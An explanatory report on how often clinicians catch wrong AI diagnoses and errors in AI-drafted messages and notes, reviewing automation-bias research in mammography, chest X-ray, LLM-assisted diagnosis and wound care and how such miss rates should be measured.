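# How often clinicians catch wrong AI diagnoses and errors in AI-drafted messages and notes

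## What counts as catching an AI error, and how is it measured?

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to read medical images, propose diagnoses and draft messages and notes. A clinician (a doctor, nurse or other professional who treats patients) usually reviews the output and accepts, changes or rejects it. This arrangement is called "human in the loop". AHRQ, the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that it relies on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they sometimes fail to do. Researchers can test this directly by giving clinicians wrong output and counting how much of it they miss.

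What the clinician has to do depends on the task, and one task is reading an image alongside an AI suggestion. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, sketch a case in which a radiologist reading a mammogram (a breast X-ray) worries about fine spikes at the edge of a lesion. After the AI tool gives the lesion a low cancer score, the radiologist drops the worry and reports the lesion as probably benign, but a later biopsy finds invasive cancer.

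A physician may also have to weigh a diagnosis from a language model, an AI system that produces text. Suppose a man arrives with sudden, tearing chest pain and the model proposes a heart attack. His blood pressure differs sharply between his arms, which points to a tear in the aorta. If he has a tear, the blood thinners that help in a heart attack could kill him. The physician catches the error by diagnosing the tear despite the model's suggestion.

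Checking drafts is a different task. Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin writes to ask which painkiller is safe, and a language model drafts a reply recommending ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding. The clinician has to notice the error and remove it before sending the reply. Clinicians also have to notice errors in notes drafted by an AI scribe, which is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The scribe might, for example, leave out a penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned.

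In all of these, the miss rate is the share of erroneous AI outputs that the clinician accepts or leaves uncorrected. The error sometimes comes from a real system, but researchers often plant it so that they know exactly what the clinician should have found.

### The vocabulary of right and wrong readings

A false negative is a diseased case that the reader calls normal, and a false positive is a healthy case that the reader calls abnormal. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls abnormal, so false negatives lower it. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls normal, so false positives lower it. These terms can describe the AI's reading or the clinician's, and the two readings can differ. If the AI misses a tumour but the radiologist sees it, only the AI has made a false negative, and the patient's tumour is still found.

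Breast radiologists rate how suspicious an image looks on a standard scale called BI-RADS. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with doctors in specialist training, used categories 1 to 5. It grouped them as benign (1 and 2), grey zone (3) and malignant (4 and 5), and counted any answer in the right group as correct. Scoring rules like this affect the miss rate, because a reader who answers 4 when the truth is 5 would be marked wrong in a study that required the exact category.

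### Where the term automation bias comes from

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available information contradicts it. The idea comes from aviation. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put pilots through a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots complied, while 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

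In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined automation bias as the errors that come from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong automated instruction, from omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the automation gave no warning. A radiologist reading a mammogram would make a commission error by ordering an unnecessary biopsy because of a false AI mark, and an omission error by missing a cancer because the AI didn't mark it.

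People overlook things even without automation, so automation may not be the cause of an omission error. Skitka tested this in *Automation*, a report for NASA, with 80 undergraduates who flew a simple computer simulation while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events but failed to announce six out of 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid's silence therefore seemed to cause most of the misses, even though the students knew that the aid was not fully reliable.

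Not every missed AI error is automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the term makes sense only if evidence against the automated cue was available to the person. They call the bias weak when people never look at that evidence and strong when they look but defer to the machine anyway. A radiologist who signs a report without opening the images and one who studies them and then gives in to the AI would both count as misses, so a hospital can't tell from the miss rate alone which problem it has. Researchers also use the term anchoring inconsistently. It usually means giving too much weight to an early judgement or piece of information, but some use it for dropping a correct first reading after seeing the AI's answer. The mammogram case from Conti and colleagues, which they label anchoring, arguably fits both meanings.

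### Why the unaided error rate matters

A radiologist who misses a cancer after a wrong AI suggestion might have missed it without the AI. To find out how much damage the suggestion did, researchers need a baseline, which is how often clinicians get the same cases wrong when they work alone. The harm is then a subtraction:

harm of a wrong suggestion = error rate with the wrong suggestion − unaided error rate

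In an invented example, radiologists misread 10% of a set of scans without AI, 5% with a correct suggestion and 40% with an incorrect one. The harm of an incorrect suggestion is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points. Someone who had only the two AI figures would subtract 5 from 40 and get 35, which overstates the harm by including the 5-point benefit of correct suggestions.

With real data, the gap between the two measures can be much larger than five points. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated computer system. The system used ordinary pop-up alerts and no AI. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. The students missed the danger in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts and 8.3% with correct alerts. When the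 system flagged a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one, they missed the danger in 77.8%. Compared with no alerts, the harm from incorrect alerts is 28.7 points. Comparing incorrect with correct alerts would give 69.5 points, more than twice as much, mainly because the task was hard and correct alerts helped a lot.

The same experiment measured the opposite mistake, withholding a safe medicine. Students did this in 7.4% of scenarios without alerts and in 64.3% when a false alert warned against the medicine, an increase of 56.9 percentage points. Skitka's simulation had no comparable baseline, because participants without the aid could not follow a wrong instruction from it. In medicine a baseline usually exists, because doctors also withhold safe drugs and call healthy scans abnormal when they work unaided.

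Whether a tool is harmful overall depends on how often it is wrong, as well as how much harm each wrong suggestion does. In the invented example, if the AI errs on a share w of cases, the radiologists' total error rate is 5% × (1 − w) + 40% × w. This equals their unaided error rate of 10% when w is one in seven (about 14%), and below that they do better with the AI than without it. This calculation assumes that they trust the AI equally at any error rate, which is doubtful, because people may grow warier of a tool that errs often. In Skitka's study, students with the aid missed far more of the six unannounced events than students without it, but they responded correctly to more events overall (about 89 of 100, compared with 84).

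The baseline also has to come from the same cases. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students judged eardrum images, first alone and then with made-up AI diagnoses that were correct for 18 images and wrong for three. Participants were already less accurate on those three images before they saw any AI diagnosis, and the gap widened afterwards. Attributing the whole final gap to the AI would therefore overstate its effect.

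Some researchers count how often the clinician's wrong answer matches the AI's wrong answer, instead of doing the subtraction. The breast imaging simulation with trainee doctors used this method to identify automation bias. The method sensibly excludes unrelated mistakes, but it still counts a trainee as biased if they would have chosen the same wrong category without the AI.

### Three ways to run the experiment

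The most direct way to get a baseline is to have the same clinicians interpret the same cases with and without AI. This is a kind of reader study, an experiment in which several clinicians interpret one set of cases under controlled conditions. The main problem is memory, because a radiologist who recognises a scan may repeat the earlier answer. So researchers often leave at least a month between the two readings, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*.

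Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the wall of an artery, on twenty brain scans. Each read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without. Each session included some scans with AI and some without, so practice could not consistently favour one condition. The radiologists did not know that ten of the scans had at least one false-positive AI finding.

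Average specificity was 0.79 both with and without AI, but the three least experienced readers did worse on the spots that the AI had wrongly marked. They rated 19 of 30 such spots as certainly free of an aneurysm without AI, and only 7 of 30 with it. An overall average mixes cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, and readers it helped with readers it misled. To measure how well readers catch errors, it is more useful to compare their ratings only where the AI was wrong.

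In a quicker version, each reader looks at a case alone and then again with the software in the same sitting. Six radiologists did this with chest X-rays in *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (2026). This design shows when a correct answer turns into a wrong one. But the second look might change an answer even without software, and the study's researchers did not statistically control for that. Committing to an answer first may also make readers harder to sway than they would be in a clinic where the AI's output is on the screen from the start.

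Another design gives the same readers some cases with correct suggestions and others with wrong ones, but no cases without AI. Readers see each case only once, so they can't be influenced by memory of an earlier reading, and each reader's results are compared with his or her own. This design can show that readers' accuracy depends on whether the AI is right, but not how much of the gap is harm from wrong suggestions and how much is help from correct ones. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) used it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* and acknowledged that they had no comparison with unaided reading, as Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reported. Differences in case difficulty can also distort the result, as they could have with the eardrum images. Lyell and colleagues avoided that problem by randomly deciding, for each student, which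 scenario came with which kind of alert.

Researchers can also randomly assign clinicians to receive either flawed or error-free output. No clinician sees a case twice or can compare good advice with bad and guess the purpose of the study. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports such a trial from 2025, with 44 physicians in Pakistan and six written cases. One group could consult unaltered diagnostic advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. For the other group, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

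Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the difference between the groups to the errors. But no group worked without AI, so the difference is again the 35 of the invented example, not the 30. Two other features of the trial make the measured difference smaller. The main score covered all six cases, including three with sound advice in both groups, which dilutes the effect of a single wrong suggestion. Consulting the model was also optional, and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial therefore estimates the effect of making flawed advice available, which is closer to how doctors use these tools but less informative about the effect of reading that advice. A third group without AI would have supplied the baseline. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, argues more generally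 that researchers should measure clinicians' performance both with and without assistance.

### Why drafts need a different measure

The subtraction works for diagnoses because a clinician working alone also gives a diagnosis, which is right or wrong. It is harder to apply to drafted messages. A doctor answering the warfarin patient from scratch might never have mentioned ibuprofen, so there is no natural unaided rate for that error. The message also contains many statements, most of which may be fine. Researchers therefore check whether the specific error was gone from the text the clinician sent or signed.

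It is easier to measure how much a clinician changed a draft than whether they caught an error. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, and the common measures include message length and edit distance, the amount of text that differs between the draft and the final version. An edit doesn't mean the clinician caught an error, since they may rewrite the greeting and leave in incorrect advice about ibuprofen.

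Researchers who track a specific error must decide in advance what counts as catching it, such as whether changing "take ibuprofen" to "ask your pharmacist about ibuprofen" is enough. Lyell and colleagues faced a similar question with prescriptions, and they gave credit to students who lowered a dangerous dose to a safe one, although the instructions were to leave the medicine out. Omissions need their own rule because there is no wrong sentence to delete, so the clinician has to add the missing fact. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, omissions may also be harder to spot for that reason. When the errors come from a real system, someone must first find them by comparing the draft with the patient's record or a recording of the visit, and any errors that person misses are left out of the count.

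In the live pilots that the messaging review covers, clinicians seldom used the AI drafts. A clinician who ignores a draft and writes a new reply removes any error in it, but may not have noticed the error or even read the draft. Counting every draft therefore makes clinicians look more watchful than counting only the drafts they used, so a miss rate is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which drafts they counted.

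## How much does a wrong AI reading mislead radiologists looking at mammograms?

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms so that radiologists don't overlook them. Within a few years researchers had evidence that it could also lead people to miss cancers. They had compared readers with and without CAD, which some newer AI experiments fail to do, so the older results help in judging the new ones.

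### How CAD marks worked

A CAD mark showed the radiologist where to look, and the radiologist decided what the spot was. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, says the FDA required radiologists to read the mammogram before they saw any marks. They also had to keep their own suspicions about a spot even if CAD hadn't marked it. Most marks were false alarms, and in one study the review cites, radiologists rejected 97.4% of them.

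Radiologists who learn to dismiss marks may still be reassured by an image without any. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* covers 861 healthy cases and 315 cancers. Readers called the woman back for more tests in 82% of the cancers that had a mark in the right place, but in only 15% of the other cancers. An unmarked image was no reason for reassurance in this set, since 36% of the healthy cases and 35% of the cancers had no marks.

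However, these figures don't include a comparison with radiologists reading without AI. Faint tumours are hard for both software and people to find, so the radiologists might have missed the unmarked tumours even without AI.

### What happened when CAD missed the cancer

In a British trial, 50 readers looked at 180 cases twice, once with R2 ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection (CAD) product, and once without. Their average sensitivity and specificity didn't differ significantly. But the software had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to reveal much about the effect of its errors. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore put together a new set of 60 cases, half of them cancers. CAD had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong places on 11, and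 left 9 unmarked.

Twenty readers from the trial read the new set with CAD. They recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with an average of 76% in the trial. The researchers couldn't tell whether CAD had misled the readers or the cancers were hard to see, so they showed the same cases to 19 other readers without CAD.

| Type of case | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
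| Cancer, marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The percentages are shares of all readers' decisions on each type of case. On the unmarked cancers, the miss rate was 54% without CAD and 79% with it, an increase of 25 percentage points. On cancers with marks only in the wrong places, the increase was 13 points.

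Some of this may reflect a difference between the two groups of readers, because the researchers couldn't assign them at random. The group with CAD recalled fewer women of every type. Its recall rate was nine points lower even for women whose cancers CAD had marked correctly, and a correct mark shouldn't make a reader miss a cancer. If these readers were more reluctant to recall anyone, the missing marks account for only about 16 of the 25 points. But the nine-point gap wasn't statistically significant, so it could also be due to chance.

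To check whether the cancers were visible at all, the researchers had six experienced readers review them again, this time knowing where each cancer was. From their answers, the researchers judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. When those six were excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it, so most of the gap remained.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could have this effect. Readers may search an unmarked image less carefully, or they may notice something ambiguous and decide it is harmless because CAD didn't mark it, a use the developers never intended. Relying on CAD in this way had been fairly safe in the trial, where each set of 60 cases contained only one or two unmarked cancers. The new set had nine, and the researchers didn't warn the readers. Of the ten readers who filled in a questionnaire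 afterwards, five thought the marks had been more useful than in the trial, apparently without noticing that the software was now missing two-thirds of the cancers.

### Which readers CAD helped and which it hurt

The trial's average result of no effect turned out to combine gains for some readers with losses for others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, went back to the decisions of all 50 readers. They defined the difficulty of a cancer as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They measured each reader's skill without CAD as

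discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls women at random scores 0 on this measure and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers then used regression models to estimate a reader's chance of recalling a cancer with and without CAD, given the reader's skill and how hard the cancer was to detect.

Guided by the models, the researchers divided the readers and the cancers into groups, then compared the readers' actual decisions with and without CAD. With CAD, the 44 less skilled readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, or about 32 more correct decisions out of nearly 2,000. The six most skilled readers did worse with CAD on the 15 difficult cancers, which at least half of all readers had missed without it. Their sensitivity on these fell by 14.5 points, from about 40% to 26%, or about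 13 fewer correct decisions out of roughly 90.

One likely reason is that CAD did poorly on the same cancers as people did. It correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the difficult ones. A skilled reader who could have found a difficult cancer without CAD would therefore usually see no mark on it, and might dismiss it for that reason.

The loss among skilled readers is a tentative finding, based on six people and with a 95% confidence interval of 3.4 to 25.7 points. The researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects appeared, which makes a striking result easier to find. They also selected the top readers by their scores without CAD. Some of those readers probably had a lucky session, and their scores would tend to drop on a second reading with or without software. Povyakalo and colleagues doubted that this mattered much, because skill and sensitivity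 were only weakly related in their data.

### CAD in everyday use in the United States

Computer-aided detection (CAD) spread quickly in the United States after Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began paying more for it in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with CAD with 130,000 read without it. Cancer registries showed which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

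Radiologists did no better overall with CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity was almost the same (91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without), and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. With CAD, they found slightly more early cancers confined to the milk ducts, 1.2 per 1,000 instead of 0.9.

More worryingly, among 107 radiologists who had worked both ways, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. This comparison removes differences in skill between radiologists, but Lehman and colleagues advised caution because it was a subgroup analysis. The radiologists typically used CAD at some clinics and not at others, so the two groups of patients may have differed.

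The gap of two to six points is much smaller than the 25 points in the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, but the two results are compatible. Lehman and colleagues counted all cancers, most of which CAD presumably marked, while the 25 points apply only to cancers that CAD left unmarked. For the same reason, the US figures don't measure how often radiologists catch the software's errors.

### When the AI suggests a wrong category

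Newer AI tools can go further than CAD and suggest how suspicious the whole mammogram is. Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens when that suggestion is wrong. They chose the suggestions themselves, but the radiologists believed a newly developed AI product had made them, as Sánchez explains. The screen could also show a heat map, a coloured overlay on the image, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes *Radiology*.

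Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category. The AI system suggested the correct category for all of the first ten, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. This 30% error rate is the same as in a small Milan experiment by Pesapane and colleagues and far above that of a system in clinical use, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

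The researchers divided the radiologists by experience. The averages in the table come from Diagnostic Imaging and from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

| Group | Radiologists | Average experience | Average experience with mammograms | Accuracy with correct suggestion | Accuracy with wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
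| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at all three experience levels did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy dropped by about 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists, 57 among moderately experienced ones and 37 among very experienced ones.

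The inexperienced group was especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the very experienced group. In a clinic, following such suggestions would tend to cause unnecessary tests and biopsies. The inexperienced radiologists also gave their own skill at choosing a category a median rating of only two out of ten, compared with nine out of ten for the AI's accuracy.

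These drops don't measure the harm from wrong suggestions, because the experiment didn't test how the radiologists would have done without AI. If they would have rated half of those 12 mammograms correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered the inexperienced group's accuracy by 30 points and the very experienced group's by less than five. If they would have rated 80% correctly, the reductions were about 60 and 35 points. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that inexperienced radiologists follow wrong suggestions, but much weaker evidence of how much experts do.

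A wrong category is also different from a missed cancer. Radiologists would normally recommend a biopsy for both category 4 and category 5, so confusing the two may make little difference to the patient, but putting a cancer in category 2 could leave it untreated. The accuracy figures count both mistakes equally. So although inexperienced radiologists got only 19.8% of categories right, they wouldn't necessarily have missed four out of five cancers.

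### A commercial AI tool and the cancers it missed

A study by Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham avoids both problems. The group had readers look at the same mammograms with and without AI, and recorded whether they recalled women who had cancer. It published its full results in *Radiology* in July 2026. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract of the study, describes ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial tool made by Lunit.

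The tool gave suspicious areas a score from 0 to 100 and marked those that scored at least 10. The researchers deliberately included many cases the tool had read wrongly. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

Experienced readers' median sensitivity on the 14 cancers that the tool had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The typical reader recalled ten of these women when working alone but only five or six when using the AI. This 32-point drop was somewhat larger than the effect Alberdi and colleagues had found for CAD two decades earlier.

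More surprisingly, readers made fewer mistakes on those 14 healthy cases with the tool's false alarms on the screen than without them. Median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the typical reader wrongly recalled 11 of the 14 women when working alone and eight or nine with AI. The low specificity without AI shows that these images were difficult.

An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* may help explain this. The tool placed three false marks on one healthy woman's mammogram, two with a score of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without AI, but only two did so with it. The researchers counted any mark on a healthy case as a false alarm, but a reader might reasonably take a score of 35 to mean that the spot is probably harmless. If so, the readers may have been following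 the AI here too.

This affects the practical advice that people draw from the study. Hall (2026) concludes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that false alarms pose comparatively little risk to a radiologist's judgement. That may be true for experienced readers and low scores, but it is less consistent with two results for inexperienced readers. Inexperienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues readily followed suggestions that were too high, and false marks swayed the least experienced readers in the brain scan experiment by Kim and colleagues.

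Everyone read without AI first and with AI second, which leaves another explanation open. If readers had become less inclined to recall women by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, which is what the researchers found. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by mixing scans with and without AI in each session. Alberdi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in readers using CAD, and a general reluctance to recall may have contributed there too. The AI could itself cause such reluctance, but the effect would then extend beyond the cancers it had missed.

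The study was also limited because it had few readers, who had little experience with AI, and it tested only one company's product. It included only six healthy cases that the tool had correctly left unmarked.

### What the eye tracking adds

Cameras recorded the Nottingham readers' fixations, which are moments when the eye rests on one spot. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Hall quotes the researchers' interpretation that when the AI failed to highlight the right area, readers searched less and so missed the lesion.

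The difference is small, at one fewer fixation every 33 seconds. The median reading time with AI ranged from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more, so readers made roughly one fewer fixation per case. On the false alarms, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 seconds without it. (AuntMinnie reports this difference in duration for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports it for the false alarms.) Both differences were statistically significant, but a 6% fall in how often readers fixated seems modest next to a fall of almost half in how many cancers they caught.

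The eye movements are only slight evidence of what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias, in which people never look at the evidence against the machine. One missing fixation could still be decisive if it would have landed on the tumour, but an average over the whole case can't show whether it would have. It would be more informative to know how often readers looked directly at the tumour and still didn't recall the woman.

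Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, takes a stronger view in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* and writes that the eye tracking explains the mechanism. He contrasts the study with another that *Radiology* published a week later, in which AI helped general radiologists find more cancers, bringing them closer to breast specialists. He attributes the difference to the person reading alongside the algorithm.

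A simpler explanation is that the studies measured different things. The 71% and 39% apply only to cancers that the AI had missed. A tool can do a lot of harm in those cases and still help overall if it finds enough of the cancers that radiologists overlook.

An earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), fits this explanation. With AI, radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately, and they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Searching this way is efficient if the AI has highlighted the cancer, but it risks missing a cancer elsewhere in the breast.

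Chen's group recommends that companies set their tools to miss fewer cancers, since readers may be able to dismiss false alarms. It also recommends not increasing the number of marks, because cases with more marks took longer to read. These goals are hard to combine because the simplest way to miss fewer cancers is to mark areas with lower scores, which produces more marks. The history of CAD also suggests that when most marks are false, readers may rely even more on the absence of marks.

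### Right category, wrong next step

In all these experiments, readers had to find something in an image. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the 2026 simulation, trainee radiologists read written descriptions of the findings instead. A version of ChatGPT wrote 15 fictional cases, and two breast radiologists checked them. Each case described the patient and her mammogram or ultrasound findings, followed by an estimate of her cancer risk attributed to AI and a sentence interpreting it.

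The researchers randomly gave each of the 20 trainees one of two questionnaires containing the same cases. If a case had a sensible estimate in one questionnaire, it had a wrong estimate in the other, and the two estimates differed by 33 to 80 percentage points. Because each case was used with both kinds of estimate, differences in difficulty couldn't explain the results. But as in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, nobody worked without AI.

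Trainees chose a BI-RADS category and then a next step: annual screening, an early follow-up scan, more imaging or a biopsy. When the AI's estimate was wrong, they chose the right next step in 67.3% of cases, compared with 84.0% when it was sensible. They chose the correct category in 62.0% of cases, compared with 72.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Trainees sometimes chose the correct category but still recommended the wrong next step. When the AI's estimate was wrong and they chose the correct category anyway, 18 of their 93 answers (19.4%) gave the next step that matched the AI's error. For instance, a trainee might recognise that a described lump is suspicious but recommend a follow-up scan instead of a biopsy because the AI puts the risk at 20%. A study that scored only categories would count this answer as a success, even though it would delay the patient's diagnosis.

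The simulation shows that a wrong estimate can affect the next step even when the category is right. It doesn't establish the researchers' broader conclusion that decisions about what to do are easier to sway than judgements about what the findings mean. They support this conclusion by reporting that a wrong category with the right next step occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations, but that figure is inconsistent with their own totals. With wrong estimates, trainees chose the right next step 101 times, and at most 75 of those answers can also have had the right category, so at least 26 of 150 (17%) combined a wrong category with the right next step. The drops of 17 points for next steps and 11 for categories also have widely overlapping margins of error.

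Nearly all of the drop in accuracy was among trainees in their first three years. They chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was sensible and 45.3% when it was wrong. Accuracy hardly changed (90.7% and 89.3%) among trainees in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. When the patient had cancer and the AI gave too low a risk, the junior trainees' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%.

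When the AI gave a sensible estimate, junior trainees put only 44% of the cancers in the right category. They may have recommended the right next step 92% of the time because they followed the AI when it was correct, or because they preferred to be safe.

The senior trainees seem to have resisted the AI better than the very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, but the tasks were very different. A written report that describes a lump with irregular edges gives a trained reader an obvious reason to doubt a low risk estimate. On a real mammogram, the reader first has to see the lump and decide that its edges are irregular, and the AI can influence both steps.

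AI can also influence readers without changing their answers. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten trainees read real mammograms alone and then again with AI. They changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings, but their confidence changed in 19.2%, usually increasing. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. A trainee whose first reading was wrong could therefore become more confident in it if the AI made the same mistake, and counting changed answers would not detect this effect.

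## Do experience and time protect clinicians from a wrong suggestion?

In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 20% of mammograms after a wrong suggestion, and very experienced ones for 45.5%. Experience seems to help, but the very experienced group had both spent more years in practice and read far more mammograms, so either or both may explain the difference. They may also have been more accurate without AI, which nobody measured.

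Experience, specialist skill and unaided accuracy could each help for a different reason. A doctor with many years in practice has seen more odd cases and more equipment failures, though possibly few cases like the one on the screen. Specialist skill, which comes from training and practice in the particular task, should help a doctor notice evidence against the AI's suggestion. Unaided accuracy is the most direct measure of the three, because a doctor who would have reached the right answer alone can compare it with the AI's wrong one.

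However, a doctor with a low miss rate may still be swayed by the AI. Suppose a specialist misreads 10% of scans alone and 40% with wrong suggestions, while a generalist misreads 40% alone and 70% with them. The wrong suggestions add 30 percentage points to both error rates. Expertise might therefore reduce the total number of errors without reducing the number that wrong suggestions add.

### Radiologists and other doctors given the same wrong advice

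Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested the effect of specialist skill by comparing 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients with the help of written advice, which was accurate for six and inaccurate for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI model and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

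About 28% of the radiologists accepted both wrong diagnoses and another 28% rejected both. Among the other doctors, 42% accepted both and 17% rejected both. Everyone else accepted one of the two, so the miss rate works out at about 50% for radiologists and 62% for the other doctors. (The researchers counted any rejection as a success, even if the doctor's own diagnosis was also wrong.)

Radiologists therefore caught more errors, but the gap between results with accurate and inaccurate advice was similar in both groups, at 40 percentage points for radiologists and 38 for the others. Everyone received advice, so these gaps combine the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. They provide no evidence that the content of the advice affected specialists less.

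Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who accepted both wrong diagnoses "susceptible", but two cases are too few to identify a lasting trait. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, about 25% would accept both by luck, close to the 28% who did. The same calculation for the other doctors gives 39%, and 42% accepted both. Not surprisingly, none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, including years in practice, predicted who was susceptible. Radiologists with more years in practice were more accurate over all eight cases, but most of those cases came with good advice.

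Distrust of AI didn't protect the radiologists either. Those who believed the advice came from CHEST-AI rated it lower than those who believed a colleague had written it, but the two groups' diagnoses were about equally accurate.

### Training and unaided accuracy in wound care

*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) examined all three kinds of expertise in a simulated study of 223 doctors and nurses. Participants judged from photographs whether the skin around a wound was macerated (softened by moisture), first without AI and then with AI recommendations, some of which were wrong.

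In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) write that correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as probable. The figure is an odds ratio, so it multiplies the number of right answers for each wrong one, not the probability of being right. For people who are right half the time, it would raise accuracy from 50% to 91%. The ratio also seems to compare correct recommendations with incorrect ones, not with working alone. The overall effect of introducing the AI, compared with unaided judgements, was unclear.

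High unaided accuracy (odds ratio 2.44), longer work experience (1.89) and formal qualifications (1.40) were associated with more correct decisions. These figures combine decisions made with right and wrong recommendations, so they don't show who resisted the wrong ones.

In an earlier paper, *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, the same group (Kücking, Hübner and colleagues) showed 210 doctors and nurses six recommendations each, three of them wrong, and counted how often they agreed with the wrong ones. People with certified training in wound care agreed with 29% of them, and people without it agreed with 46%. Those who had been more accurate without AI also agreed less often. Age, a rough stand-in for years in practice, made no difference. Some of the participants may also have taken part in the group's later study.

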